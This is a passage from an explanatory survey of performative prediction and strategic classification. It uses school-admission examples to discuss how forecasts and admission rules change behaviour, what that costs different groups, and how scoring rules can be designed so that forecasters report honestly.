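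Suppose a town's share is 0.3 + 0.2θ + 0.3θ². This share matches Oak and Elm at forecasts of 0 and 1 but is lower in between. The district assumes a straight line that starts at 0.3, and tries forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, it estimates a slope of 0.425 and calculates that the best forecast is about 0.58. The true risk there is 0.254. Retraining would have done slightly better, settling at 0.45 with a risk of 0.248, and a forecast of 1.0 has a risk of 0.200.

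In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the plug-in method quickly reached a low risk and then stopped improving. The risk at which it stopped depended on how wrong the model was. Methods without a model improved much more slowly. The guarantee is weak when even a few people behave unexpectedly. If 5% of families do something the model does not cover, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee allows an extra risk of 0.20, as much as the lowest total risk in Oak and Elm. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups.

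### Ruling out forecasts without trying them

A district that does not trust any model of the response could use a bandit method, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing many machines must decide how long to keep trying new ones before staying with the best so far. The usual measure of success is regret, the total extra loss over all rounds compared with choosing the best option every time.

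Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, observe that a forecaster learns more than gamblers, who see only the payout of the slot machine they play. After publishing a forecast of 0.6, a district sees families' actual choices and can calculate how any other forecast would have scored on those same choices.

On those data, a forecast of 0 has a risk of 0.60. If the district published 0, families would choose differently, but with a sensitivity of 0.5 the new population would be at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 from the current one. The risk of publishing 0 is therefore at least 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The current forecast has a risk of only 0.24, so the district can discard 0 without trying it. By the same reasoning, it can discard all forecasts below 0.1. If it next publishes 1.0 and finds a risk of 0.20, it can discard all forecasts below 0.2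 and all those between 0.5 and 0.7.

The method does not require a convex risk, and with enough rounds its final predictor comes close to the best one. But progress can be very slow. In the worst case, halving the bound on the final error takes 8 times as many rounds with one parameter and 128 times as many with five. When people barely respond, the number of parameters matters much less. For linear shifts, a faster version has a total regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

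The district must know an upper limit for the sensitivity before it starts, which may be what it hoped to learn. If it wrongly believed the limit was 0.3, it would conclude after one year that a forecast of 1.0 has a risk of at least 0.28. It would then permanently discard the best forecast.

### Counting in admissions years

A school district usually needs a full admissions year for one deployment. Izzo and colleagues consider their method practical because many machine learning systems update every few days. A website that updates every three days makes about 120 deployments a year, a number that would take a district about 120 years.

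The table gives the minimum number of admissions years each method needs before it can use an estimate of the response. The figures assume that nothing else changes demand. Bandit search has no fixed minimum, so the table gives the factor by which the number of years must increase to halve the guaranteed error in the worst case.

| Method | What the district must know | One parameter | Ten parameters | What makes it fail |
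|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performative gradient descent | The general form of the data | 2 years | 11 years | Noise between years, or a risk with several low points |
| Two-stage method | That the response is linear | 2 years | 11 years | A curved response |
| Plug-in method with a single unknown response strength | A reasonable model of the response | 2 years | 2 years | A poor model, however much data there is |
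| Bandit search | An upper limit on the sensitivity | 8 times as many | 4,096 times as many | A limit that is too low |

Only the plug-in method looks feasible for a predictor with many parameters, and only with a very simple model of the response. Even then, two years are not enough in practice, because unrelated changes in demand would distort the estimate. Neighbouring districts could instead pool their results from a single year. A district with enough applicants could also show different forecasts to successive small groups within one year, as Cox and colleagues propose, although the results would be less clear if families compared forecasts.

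Trying out forecasts also causes problems besides the years it takes. If Oak and Elm's district publishes 0.2 to learn how families respond, 400 families ask for Oak, and staffing the school for 200 would leave it badly understaffed. The district could base staffing on its best private estimate instead, but families would still have chosen schools based on a number the district did not believe.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that anyone who could simulate the response efficiently could run as many deployments as they liked on a computer. Boston's choice model is the closest thing to such a simulation in this field, but it leaves out the response to forecasts. If a simulation used the wrong b, the district would quickly reach the wrong answer.

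### One predictor for several aims

A new school board may change a district's aims after its analysts have fitted their model. Kim and Perdomo propose a performative omnipredictor for such cases. Users with different aims can each use this single predictor to derive a decision rule that does almost as well as the best rule in a chosen class. They prove that such predictors exist, and that a learner can find them efficiently, if forecasts change people's outcomes but not their features.

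The predictor estimates each person's outcome under every possible decision, so a district can use the same estimates for different aims. The student from the earlier example has a 50% chance of graduating without extra help and an 80% chance with it. A classmate's chances are 85% and 90%. If the district wants as many graduates as possible, it helps both. If it has only one place on its programme, it helps the first student. If it pays for help only when the gain is at least 40 points, it helps neither.

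The proof requires that a specified set of statistical tests cannot tell real outcomes from ones simulated using the predictor. It does not require perfect estimates for every student. The tests depend on the aims and decision rules the predictor must serve, so the guarantee does not cover aims outside the agreed range.

The estimates still require suitable data. If the school helps exactly the students its current model flags, its records contain no similar students who went without help, and the district again faces the identification problem. Like outcome performativity in general, the method is a poor fit for offers of seats at a full school, but it could help a district advise families on which schools to research.

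### Changing people while learning from them

Suppose Oak and Elm's district tries a forecasting tool on 200 families before giving it to all 1,000. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on such a group will predict for everyone else if the group, the wider population or both react to the model.

Their guarantees depend on the response rate, the share of people in the sample whose data change after the predictions. A higher rate allows a larger gap between the model's error on the sample and its error on the population. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. For example, the 200 families might be trackers who make the tool look excellent, while most other families are hermits who do the opposite of what it predicts.

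Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. The possible error also grows as a model is repeatedly retrained on the same reacting group, and if the reactions are strong enough, it can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers therefore advise using the model fitted before anyone reacted, and using later data only to estimate how many people react. In the Oak and Elm pilot, the district would keep its original forecasts of families' choices and count how many of the 200 changed their lists.

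This advice is compatible with the case for experiments because the two concern different questions. An experiment that varies the forecasts changes families' behaviour to measure their response, which makes it harder to see what they would have done without a forecast. A district that wants to know both needs some towns where it publishes no forecast.

Under this trade-off, the guarantee weakens as more people react, but actual errors do not necessarily grow. A district that modelled the reaction well might do better than the bound suggests. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are looser because they make few assumptions about how people react.

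German employment records illustrate the size of the bounds. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's logarithmic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Of that 0.30, 0.29 comes from the possible reaction of 3% of the sample. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The records do not show whether a prediction caused any of the changes.

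In a second illustration, they simulate a job centre that trains between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at the highest predicted risk. They assume that everyone trained finds work. The bound grows as the centre trains more people, but the simulation cannot show how a real programme would affect the model's accuracy.

Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kirev and colleagues on when learning is possible if people respond linearly to a yes-or-no classifier. They also describe a central limit theorem from the same year by Li and colleagues, which shows that, in large samples, the gap between a model retrained on a sample and one retrained on the whole population follows a bell curve. That result could help a district put error margins around its retrained model.

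### How much of this has left the computer

Researchers have tested ways of measuring responses on real applicants more than they have tested ways of optimising for them. Chile's warning line showed how families reacted to a forecast of their own risk, and the New South Wales scores showed how applicants reacted to the previous year's results. The researchers did not search for the best forecast in either study.

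The tests of performative gradient descent, the two-stage method and the plug-in method all used simulated responses. In one test, Izzo and colleagues wrote a formula for how spammers would react to a spam filter, and found that their method reduced the filter's loss by about 9% compared with ordinary gradient steps. Such tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold or nearly hold, but they provide no evidence that families' responses satisfy those assumptions.

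Missing records are part of the reason. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that standard datasets rarely include the predictions that people received. Four years later, Rodemann and colleagues could not fully apply their bounds to the German data because historical predictions are usually unavailable. A district could easily avoid this gap by storing, with each application, the forecast the family saw and the date they saw it.

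## Applicants and schools that adapt to a decision rule

Families respond to admission rules as well as to forecasts. When a school admits children by exam score, some parents pay for coaching, and the scores then measure ability less accurately. Machine learning researchers study this problem as strategic classification. An institution announces a decision rule, people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision, and the institution applies the rule to the changed features.

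*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of books. Children whose parents own more books tend to do better at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to choose promising pupils. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads. The number of books would then reveal little about the child. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law, since a traffic forecast can fill an empty road without any driver trying to manipulate the forecast.

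### Coaching for a selective school

Strategic classification is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player, here the institution, moves first. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies the idea to an email provider that commits to a spam filter and senders who then rewrite their messages to get past it. Because rewriting takes effort and senders want profit rather than the worst possible result for the provider, a provider that planned for the worst case would be too pessimistic.

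Hardt and colleagues modeled how people adapt to a decision rule. Let f(x) be 1 if the rule accepts a person with features x and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing x to x′. Each person chooses the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). The institution wants its decision on x′ to be the right decision for the original x.

Oak and Elm admit by lottery, so their applicants have no score to raise. Suppose a selective school wants every child with a true score of 70 or more out of 100, and has room for them all. It has 1,000 applicants, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Coaching raises a child's exam score but not their true score. Each point costs a tenth of what a seat is worth to the family, so families will pay for up to 10 points.

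If the pass mark is 70, every applicant with a true score of 60 or more can reach it, and the school admits 400 children instead of 300. Raising the mark to 80 solves this problem, because children with true scores below 70 will no longer pay for enough coaching to reach it. But qualified children with true scores between 70 and 80 now need coaching to pass. Costs in the table are in units of the value of one seat.

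| Pass mark | Lowest true score admitted | Unqualified children admitted | Coaching costs of qualified children | Coaching costs of unqualified children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 65 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Families spend the same total on coaching at all three marks. A higher mark transfers the cost from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

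In performative prediction, the pass mark is the predictor θ, and D(θ) is the set of exam scores after coaching, together with the right decision for each child. A mark of 70 leaves no scores between 60 and 70 and puts 100 coached children at exactly 70. Strategic classification is thus a special case of the distribution map in which the population changes because each person decides whether changing is worthwhile. The general map allows the population to change for any reason.

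The sensitivity here is about 0.2. If the mark rises by a point, about 100 coached children score one point higher, and 10 give up coaching and drop back by 10 points. But the retraining theorem doesn't apply, because the loss counts wrong decisions and so changes in jumps.

The performatively optimal mark is 80, but every mark from 75 to 80 is stable. Suppose the school learns afterwards which children were qualified, and considers admitting an unqualified child as bad as rejecting a qualified one. At a mark of 72, the coached children who just pass include 80 unqualified and 20 qualified ones, so the school has reason to raise the mark slightly. At 77, the same group contains 30 unqualified and 70 qualified children, so the school has no reason to exclude them. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that stable marks generally form a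 range with the institution's optimum at the top. They see this as an argument for the lower marks in the range, which cost qualified people less. In the example, a mark of 75 cuts qualified families' costs by three quarters but leads to 50 wrong admissions.

### Finding the best rule

Hardt and colleagues designed an algorithm for costs that are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones. Coaching at a fixed price per point meets this condition. For the selective school, the algorithm comes down to four steps:

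1. Collect the true scores of past applicants, and the right decision for each.
2. Add 10 points to each score, the most that a family would pay for.
3. Try each of the resulting scores as a pass mark and count the wrong decisions.
4. Publish the mark with the fewest.

With enough data, this method can get as close as the school wants to the best possible accuracy. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the rule only slightly and the assumed costs of gaming were partly wrong. But the school needs to know the price of coaching and have scores from before families began buying it. If coaching cost half as much as the school believed, a cutoff of 80 would admit everyone with a true score of 60 or more.

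For general costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. An institution might settle for a rule that it can't improve by changing the decision for any one type of applicant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that even finding such a rule is as hard as a family of search problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The paper also shows that finding an approximately stable predictor is probably intractable in general once the sensitivity is slightly above γ/β, the limit for retraining. These worst-case results matter more for rules that combine many features than for a school with one exam, which can check every pass mark.

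### Who pays for a higher pass mark

Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted. For the selective school, it rises from zero when the pass mark is 70 to a sixth of a seat's value when the pass mark is 80. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution using the rule that would be best if nobody gamed it can become more accurate only by increasing the burden.

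The burden also differs between groups. Suppose each point gained through coaching costs half the applicants 0.2 of the value of a seat, perhaps because the same fee is a bigger sacrifice for a poorer family. Call this half group B and the rest group A, with 500 children in each and the same spread of true scores. Families in group B will pay for at most 5 points, so their children need a true score of at least 75 to reach the pass mark of 80.

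No single mark is now right for both groups. A mark of 80 selects correctly from group A but rejects 25 qualified children from group B, while a mark of 75 selects correctly from group B but admits 25 unqualified children from group A. Any mark in between produces some of each mistake, and the total is always 25. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove the general result that, when an institution must use one rule for everyone, any sensible rule wrongly admits people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects people only from the group with higher costs.

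By Milli and colleagues' measure, group B's burden is twice group A's at every mark, so the gap widens as the mark rises, from 0.04 of a seat per qualified child at a mark of 75 to 0.17 at 80. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a measure that would give the opposite impression, because it counts only the effort that qualified people actually make. At a mark of 80, qualified families in group A spend 25 seats' worth on coaching and those in group B only 12.5, because half of the group B families who need coaching have given up. A district that surveyed spending on tutors could wrongly conclude that poorer families bear less of the burden.

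A group can also be at a disadvantage when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When a lender raises its threshold, a larger share of the black borrowers who repay have to improve their scores, and by more points. The study used real repayment records but assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so it doesn't measure the effort or money borrowers actually spent.

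### Subsidies that make applicants worse off

Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing coaching to help group B can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the selective school has chosen a mark of 75 because it dislikes rejecting qualified children more than admitting unqualified ones. It then pays half of group B's coaching costs, reducing them to 0.1 per point. A mark of 80 is now right for both groups, so the school raises its mark from 75.

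A child in group B with a true score of 72 used to need 3 points at 0.2 each, which cost 0.6, and now needs 8 points at 0.1 each, which costs 0.8. A child with a true score of 75 used to get in without coaching and now pays 0.5. In group A, unqualified children lose their seats, and qualified children who need coaching pay more. Only the school gains, provided the subsidy doesn't cost it too much. Everyone would be at least as well off if coaching didn't exist and the mark were 70.

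*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) is more encouraging about a different kind of subsidy. It studies "recourse", in which an institution tells rejected people what they could change to be accepted. The subsidy lowers the cost of those changes but not the cost of manipulation. In this model, a larger subsidy never increases people's total costs, and it eventually eliminates the difference in costs between groups. The difference between groups in how many people take up recourse is certain to shrink only once the subsidy is large enough.

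### When the number of seats is fixed

Most popular schools cannot admit everyone who passes. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies applicants who compete for a fixed number of places, so each applicant's result depends on everyone else's effort.

Suppose the selective school gives its 300 seats to the highest scorers, and each point added to a score again takes 0.1 units of effort. If families expected a cutoff of 78, the 320 children with true scores of 68 or more could reach it and would compete for the 300 seats. The cutoff would rise to 80, where exactly 300 children would either score high enough already or be willing to make the effort. The 300 children with the highest true scores get in, and competition raises the cutoff without any decision by the school. Liu and colleagues prove that if applicants differ only in skill, their combined effort leaves each applicant's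 chance of admission unchanged.

A school that admits everyone above a pass mark could lower the mark to reduce the burden on qualified families, though it would also admit a few unqualified applicants. Announcing a lower minimum score would have no effect if the number of seats were fixed, because the cutoff would then depend on the applicants' scores.

If group B pays twice as much per point, the cutoff settles at 77.5. Children in group A then need a true score of 67.5 and children in group B need 72.5, so group A gets 25 more of the 300 seats than group B. Liu and colleagues model the disadvantage slightly differently, as a poorer environment in which the same effort produces a lower score, but find the same kind of effect. They call the disadvantaged group's overall chance of admission "access".

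They also find that a lottery can improve access. Suppose the school enters its 600 highest scorers in a draw for the 300 seats. A place in the draw gives a child only a 50% chance of a seat, so families pay for half as many points as before. Group B's expected number of seats rises from about 138 to 147, and total spending on coaching drops by three quarters. But the average true score of the children admitted falls from about 85 to 70.

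Liu and colleagues show that even a school that cares only about its own students' scores can sometimes benefit from a lottery. When a few applicants are far more able than the rest, the school can sometimes raise those scores by guaranteeing places to the top scorers and giving those just below a smaller chance. This result assumes that the school values the extra points that effort produces, as it might if applicants were studying. It doesn't apply to the coaching example, where the extra points are worthless.

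The theorem that effort preserves the ranking also assumes that candidates are ranked before they exert any effort. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models candidates whose scores depend only on effort and random noise. Effort can be harder for one group than another, and the amount of noise can also differ between groups.

### Rewarding study instead of coaching

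A family could also pay for lessons that teach the child mathematics. The child's true score would then rise, and the school would be right to admit them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when an institution that sees only results can get people to choose useful effort over gaming.

In their main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade more than an hour of study. If each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Study remains the best choice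 as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. A student can gain the same points in less time, with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, so no set of weights will lead the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some set of weights will work whenever gaming can't produce the same marks with less effort than study. They also prove that if every weighted sum fails, so does any more complicated rule that never lowers a student's score for a higher mark.

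The selective school could apply this by counting several years of classwork alongside the exam, if study improved both and coaching improved only the exam. It would first have to know what study and coaching each improve. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule that rewards improvement always involves working out causes and effects. For example, a rule that rewards owning books might do some good if reading at home helps children learn, but buying books will achieve nothing if children with more books do better only because their educated parents also help with homework. Records of past pupils could look the same in both cases.

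### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a school can prevent gaming for long by keeping its rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

The coaching example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose the pass mark is 80, but the school doesn't announce it, and outsiders think 70 and 80 are equally likely. An outsider whose child has a true score of 72 believes the child already has a 50% chance of admission. Coaching the child up to 80 would raise that chance to 100% but cost 0.8 of the value of a seat, so the family doesn't pay for it, and the school rejects the child. An insider with an identical child pays for the coaching, and the child gets in. Outsiders' children need a true score of at least 75 to get in, as if coaching cost their families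 twice as much.

People also take time to learn a rule, and some learn it sooner than others. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that an institution could start with the mark it would use if nobody gamed the rule and raise it gradually. The selective school would then raise its mark from 70 to 80 over several years, sparing qualified families some coaching while few applicants were gaming the exam.

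*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) addresses secrecy and improvement together. In its model, people may misunderstand the rule or not know which of their features affect which others. A family that doesn't know whether classwork counts, or whether extra reading improves classwork, may work on the wrong things even if the school has chosen its weights well.

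### Choosing a high school to get into university

Families in Texas changed schools in response to a university admission rule. From 1998, the state guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to students who graduated in the top tenth of their high school class. A student could therefore improve their chances by attending a school with weaker classmates. The same student might rank 40th out of 300 at a competitive school but 15th at another.

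Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for Position*, compared students' moves between eighth and tenth grade in the three years before the rule began and the three years after. They found that some students who had both a reason to avoid strong classmates and a suitable alternative school did so, usually by choosing their neighbourhood high school over a more competitive magnet school, a public school that draws students from a wide area. At their new schools, these students typically displaced minority students from the top tenth. This slightly reduced minority students' share of the guaranteed places, even though the rule was meant to widen access to university.

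A university's admission rule can therefore change demand for a school district's high schools. A choice model like Boston's, fitted to these students' choices, would represent the change as a stronger preference for neighbourhood schools. If the state then repealed the guarantee, the model's forecast would be wrong for the reason Lucas gave.

### What strategy-proof assignment leaves open

Under Boston's old immediate acceptance mechanism, families also adapted their ranked lists of schools. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes a parents' group that met to discuss tactics. It advised families to make their first choice a school they liked but few others wanted, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families didn't use these tactics, or used them badly. About 19% of the students in the study listed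 two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and about 27% of those students were left unassigned.

Such strategic lists led the city to adopt deferred acceptance, as Ionescu, Du and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation*. That mechanism is strategy-proof, so families who know the tactics lose their advantage. But strategy-proofness takes each child's priorities and each family's preferences as given, and families can still change both.

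Families can change their address, for example. Suppose Oak gives priority to families who live within a mile, and 300 of its 600 applicants do. They all get in, and the other 300 compete for the remaining 200 seats, so each has a two in three chance. A family that can afford to rent a flat within the mile can guarantee itself a seat, which leaves one fewer for everyone outside. Deferred acceptance doesn't discourage the move, because it applies whatever priority the new address brings.

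Exam scores work the same way. If the selective school belonged to a strategy-proof system, families would list it honestly but still pay for coaching, because the score determines the child's priority.

Families' beliefs can also change an honest list of schools, as they did when overconfident Chilean families stopped looking too early. The Texas families would have had no reason to misstate their preferences under a strategy-proof system. They genuinely preferred the schools where their children would rank higher, at least while the university rule lasted.

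### Schools that try to change the prediction

Schools can respond to predictors too. Ionescu and colleagues consider tools that use earlier students' results to predict how well a student would do at each school. One such tool, SmartChoice, was shown to focus groups of parents in 2008. Each student uses the tool once, but schools take part every year, so they can benefit from influencing later predictions. A school that finds some students expensive to teach could do less for them now, so that their results suffer and the tool recommends other schools to similar students.

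*Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2023) works out the incentive for two schools with one seat each. Every year, two students choose schools in random order, one cheap to teach and the other expensive. If both schools treat the expensive student equally well, each has a 50% chance of getting that student. Suppose instead that one school treats the expensive student worse than its rival does, and that students fully trust an accurate tool.

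1. Half the time, the expensive student chooses first, follows the tool's advice and goes to the rival.
2. The other half of the time, the cheap student chooses first. This student would do equally well at either school, so takes the rival's seat half the time and leaves the expensive student to the school with the worse treatment.

That school's chance of getting the expensive student is therefore 25% instead of 50%. In general, the chance is 1/2 − t(2a − 1)/4, where t is the share of students who trust the tool and a is its accuracy. If half the students trust a tool that is right 80% of the time, the chance is 42.5%. A more accurate and more trusted tool gives schools a stronger reason to treat expensive students badly. When all students trust a perfectly accurate tool, a school benefits from doing so if it values next year's results more than two thirds as much as this year's.

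In the 2021 simulations, some students were harmed more than others, and once one school had started using the tool, others had reason to go further. Strategy-proof assignment doesn't protect students, because the tool has already changed what they want. The evidence comes only from theory and simulation, and neither paper documents a real school doing this. The theory also simplifies schools' choices by assuming that each school always treats expensive students the same way. If every student is expensive to teach, a school has no reason to use the tool, because it can't replace them with cheaper ones.

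One defence is to base predictions only on data from before the tool was introduced, which schools can no longer influence. But these predictions go out of date. A school that later improved its teaching would never get credit for it, and families would keep choosing schools by how well they taught years ago.

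## When accuracy is the wrong goal

A false forecast, 1.0, has the lowest average error for Oak and Elm, because a forecaster with influence can reduce error by making people more alike. A planner who wants to fill both schools evenly would publish 0.4, which is also false.

| Aim | Forecast | Share who ask for Oak | Average error (performative risk) | Children Oak turns away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
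| Lowest error about individual families | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 300 |
| A forecast that comes true | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 100 |
| Even enrolment | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 |

Of these three forecasts, the one with the lowest error turns away the most children.

### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Suppose the district pays a consultant according to the accuracy of the forecast. A scoring rule sets the payment once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if they always expect to earn less by doing so. The squared error used for Oak and Elm, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper when forecasts don't influence the outcome. If the consultant believes the share will be p and reports θ, the expected error is (θ − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected error is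 smallest when θ = p.

Once the report changes p, the consultant can reduce the second term too. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are populations with a single accurate forecast where a false forecast scores better. If the population's response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at an end of the forecast range.

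A small exaggeration for Oak shows why:

1. The consultant reports 0.61 instead of 0.60, and the share rises to 0.605. The forecast is now wrong by half a point, which adds only 0.000025 to the error.
2. Families have also become slightly more alike, which lowers the second term by about 0.001, some 40 times as much.
3. The cost of a small exaggeration grows with its square, while the gain grows in proportion to it. Some exaggeration therefore pays whenever the gain isn't exactly zero.

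The maximum distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best-scoring forecast misses the actual share by at most b|θ − 0.5|, where θ is the forecast and b is the absolute value of the response strength. For Oak and Elm, the bound is 25 percentage points at a forecast of 1.0, and the actual miss is 20. The researchers also simulated forecasts of five outcomes in 948 randomly generated populations with linear responses. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's five probabilities and the true ones was 0.10.

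With two outcomes, the district can make the distortion as small as it likes by using a different scoring rule, provided it knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule penalizes errors exponentially more as the forecast rises. For Oak and Elm, a rule that limits the miss to one point would lead the consultant to report 62%, and 61% of families would ask for Oak. But the penalty for a small error would be about 22,000 times as large near 70% as near 50%, so a consultant would have little reason to take care over forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee penalizes errors very unevenly across forecasts.

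Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can reduce the worst-case distortion below a certain level. That level grows roughly in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. A town with three schools therefore can't solve the problem by changing how it pays its consultant.

A scoring rule can also favour one accurate forecast over another. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's forecast affects whether a bank suffers a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have equally good expected Brier scores, better than the 60% forecast's, because they leave less uncertainty, but the bank's customers would prefer the 10% forecast.

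### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

Forecasters can remove a forecast's influence by predicting what would follow from each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is for high cases, and distancing keeps cases low, a single forecast is always wrong. A pair of forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", can be right whatever officials do. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision.

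But the forecaster can still influence the decision. Suppose a district will fund whichever of two tutoring schemes has the higher predicted pass rate. The true rates are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. An honest forecaster gets the first scheme funded and expects a Brier error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely predicts 20% for the first gets the second funded and expects an error of only 0.19, because the second scheme's results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because the district never tries the first scheme.

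In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each for the difference between their own score and the average of the others'. If the district picks a more predictable scheme, everyone's score rises together and nobody gains. Hudson proves that if the forecasters all know the true probabilities, and the district acts on the most favourable forecast for each option, it chooses the best option and receives an honest forecast for it. Only this kind of zero-sum contest has that effect. In experiments with simple simulated forecasters, the contest also removed manipulation the forecasters had already learned.

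The same subtraction would stop the district and the local newspaper from exaggerating Oak's popularity. When each tried to minimise its own error, both published 0.7. If each instead tried to beat the other, the error from families' differing choices would cancel out, and each one's best forecast would be 0.6, whatever the other published.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty when a forecast may affect decisions in any way at all, even if the forecasts are conditional. Their remedy is to leave the unavoidable uncertainty out of the score and penalise only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For n families, an unbiased estimate of the Brier penalty is

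(p̂ − θ)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share who asked for Oak. The subtraction corrects for chance variation in p̂. With 1,000 families, a forecast of 1.0 has a penalty of almost 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 has one of about zero, so the consultant no longer gains by exaggerating. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each decision, which a district with 1,000 applicants has and someone forecasting a single bank run doesn't.

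### An accurate forecast can be the worst one

Even if the district got an honest forecast, it might not want it. Perdomo, who proved that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average however abruptly people respond, also shows that such forecasts can have the highest possible error about individuals. The proof that they exist starts from an apparently harder problem:

1. Imagine an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome, with the aim of making the forecasts look bad.
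2. Existing methods keep the average error close to zero even against this opponent. Before each forecast, they check earlier errors in similar cases. If outcomes there were higher than forecast, they raise the new forecast, and if lower, they reduce it, until the past errors balance.
3. Real people can't be harder to forecast than the opponent, so the same guarantee holds for them.
4. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the prediction rules used so far at random for each new person. The remaining average error roughly halves each time the number of observations quadruples.

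The forecasts can match outcomes both overall and within many chosen groups. Like other results on outcome performativity, the proof applies better to families' applications than to offers of seats.

In Perdomo's example of a forecast that is accurate but bad, people behave almost exactly as forecast. In a school version, a family's probability of asking for Oak is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below if it is more. Forecasts that alternate at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% are right on average. But about half the families choose each school and the forecasts don't show which families will choose which, so the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01.

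Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should both match outcomes and steer people. That follows if the goal is to predict individuals with low error. But for a planner with 500 seats at each school, the forecast with the highest error is almost ideal, because it sends about 500 families to each. A forecast of 1 would send 990 families to Oak. The example therefore supports choosing a goal before judging a forecast, but not steering people towards predictability.

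### Medical models that harm patients and still test well

In medicine, aiming for accurate predictions can shorten patients' lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it helped most.

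A hypothetical example shows why the usual test misses the harm. Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only the first group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
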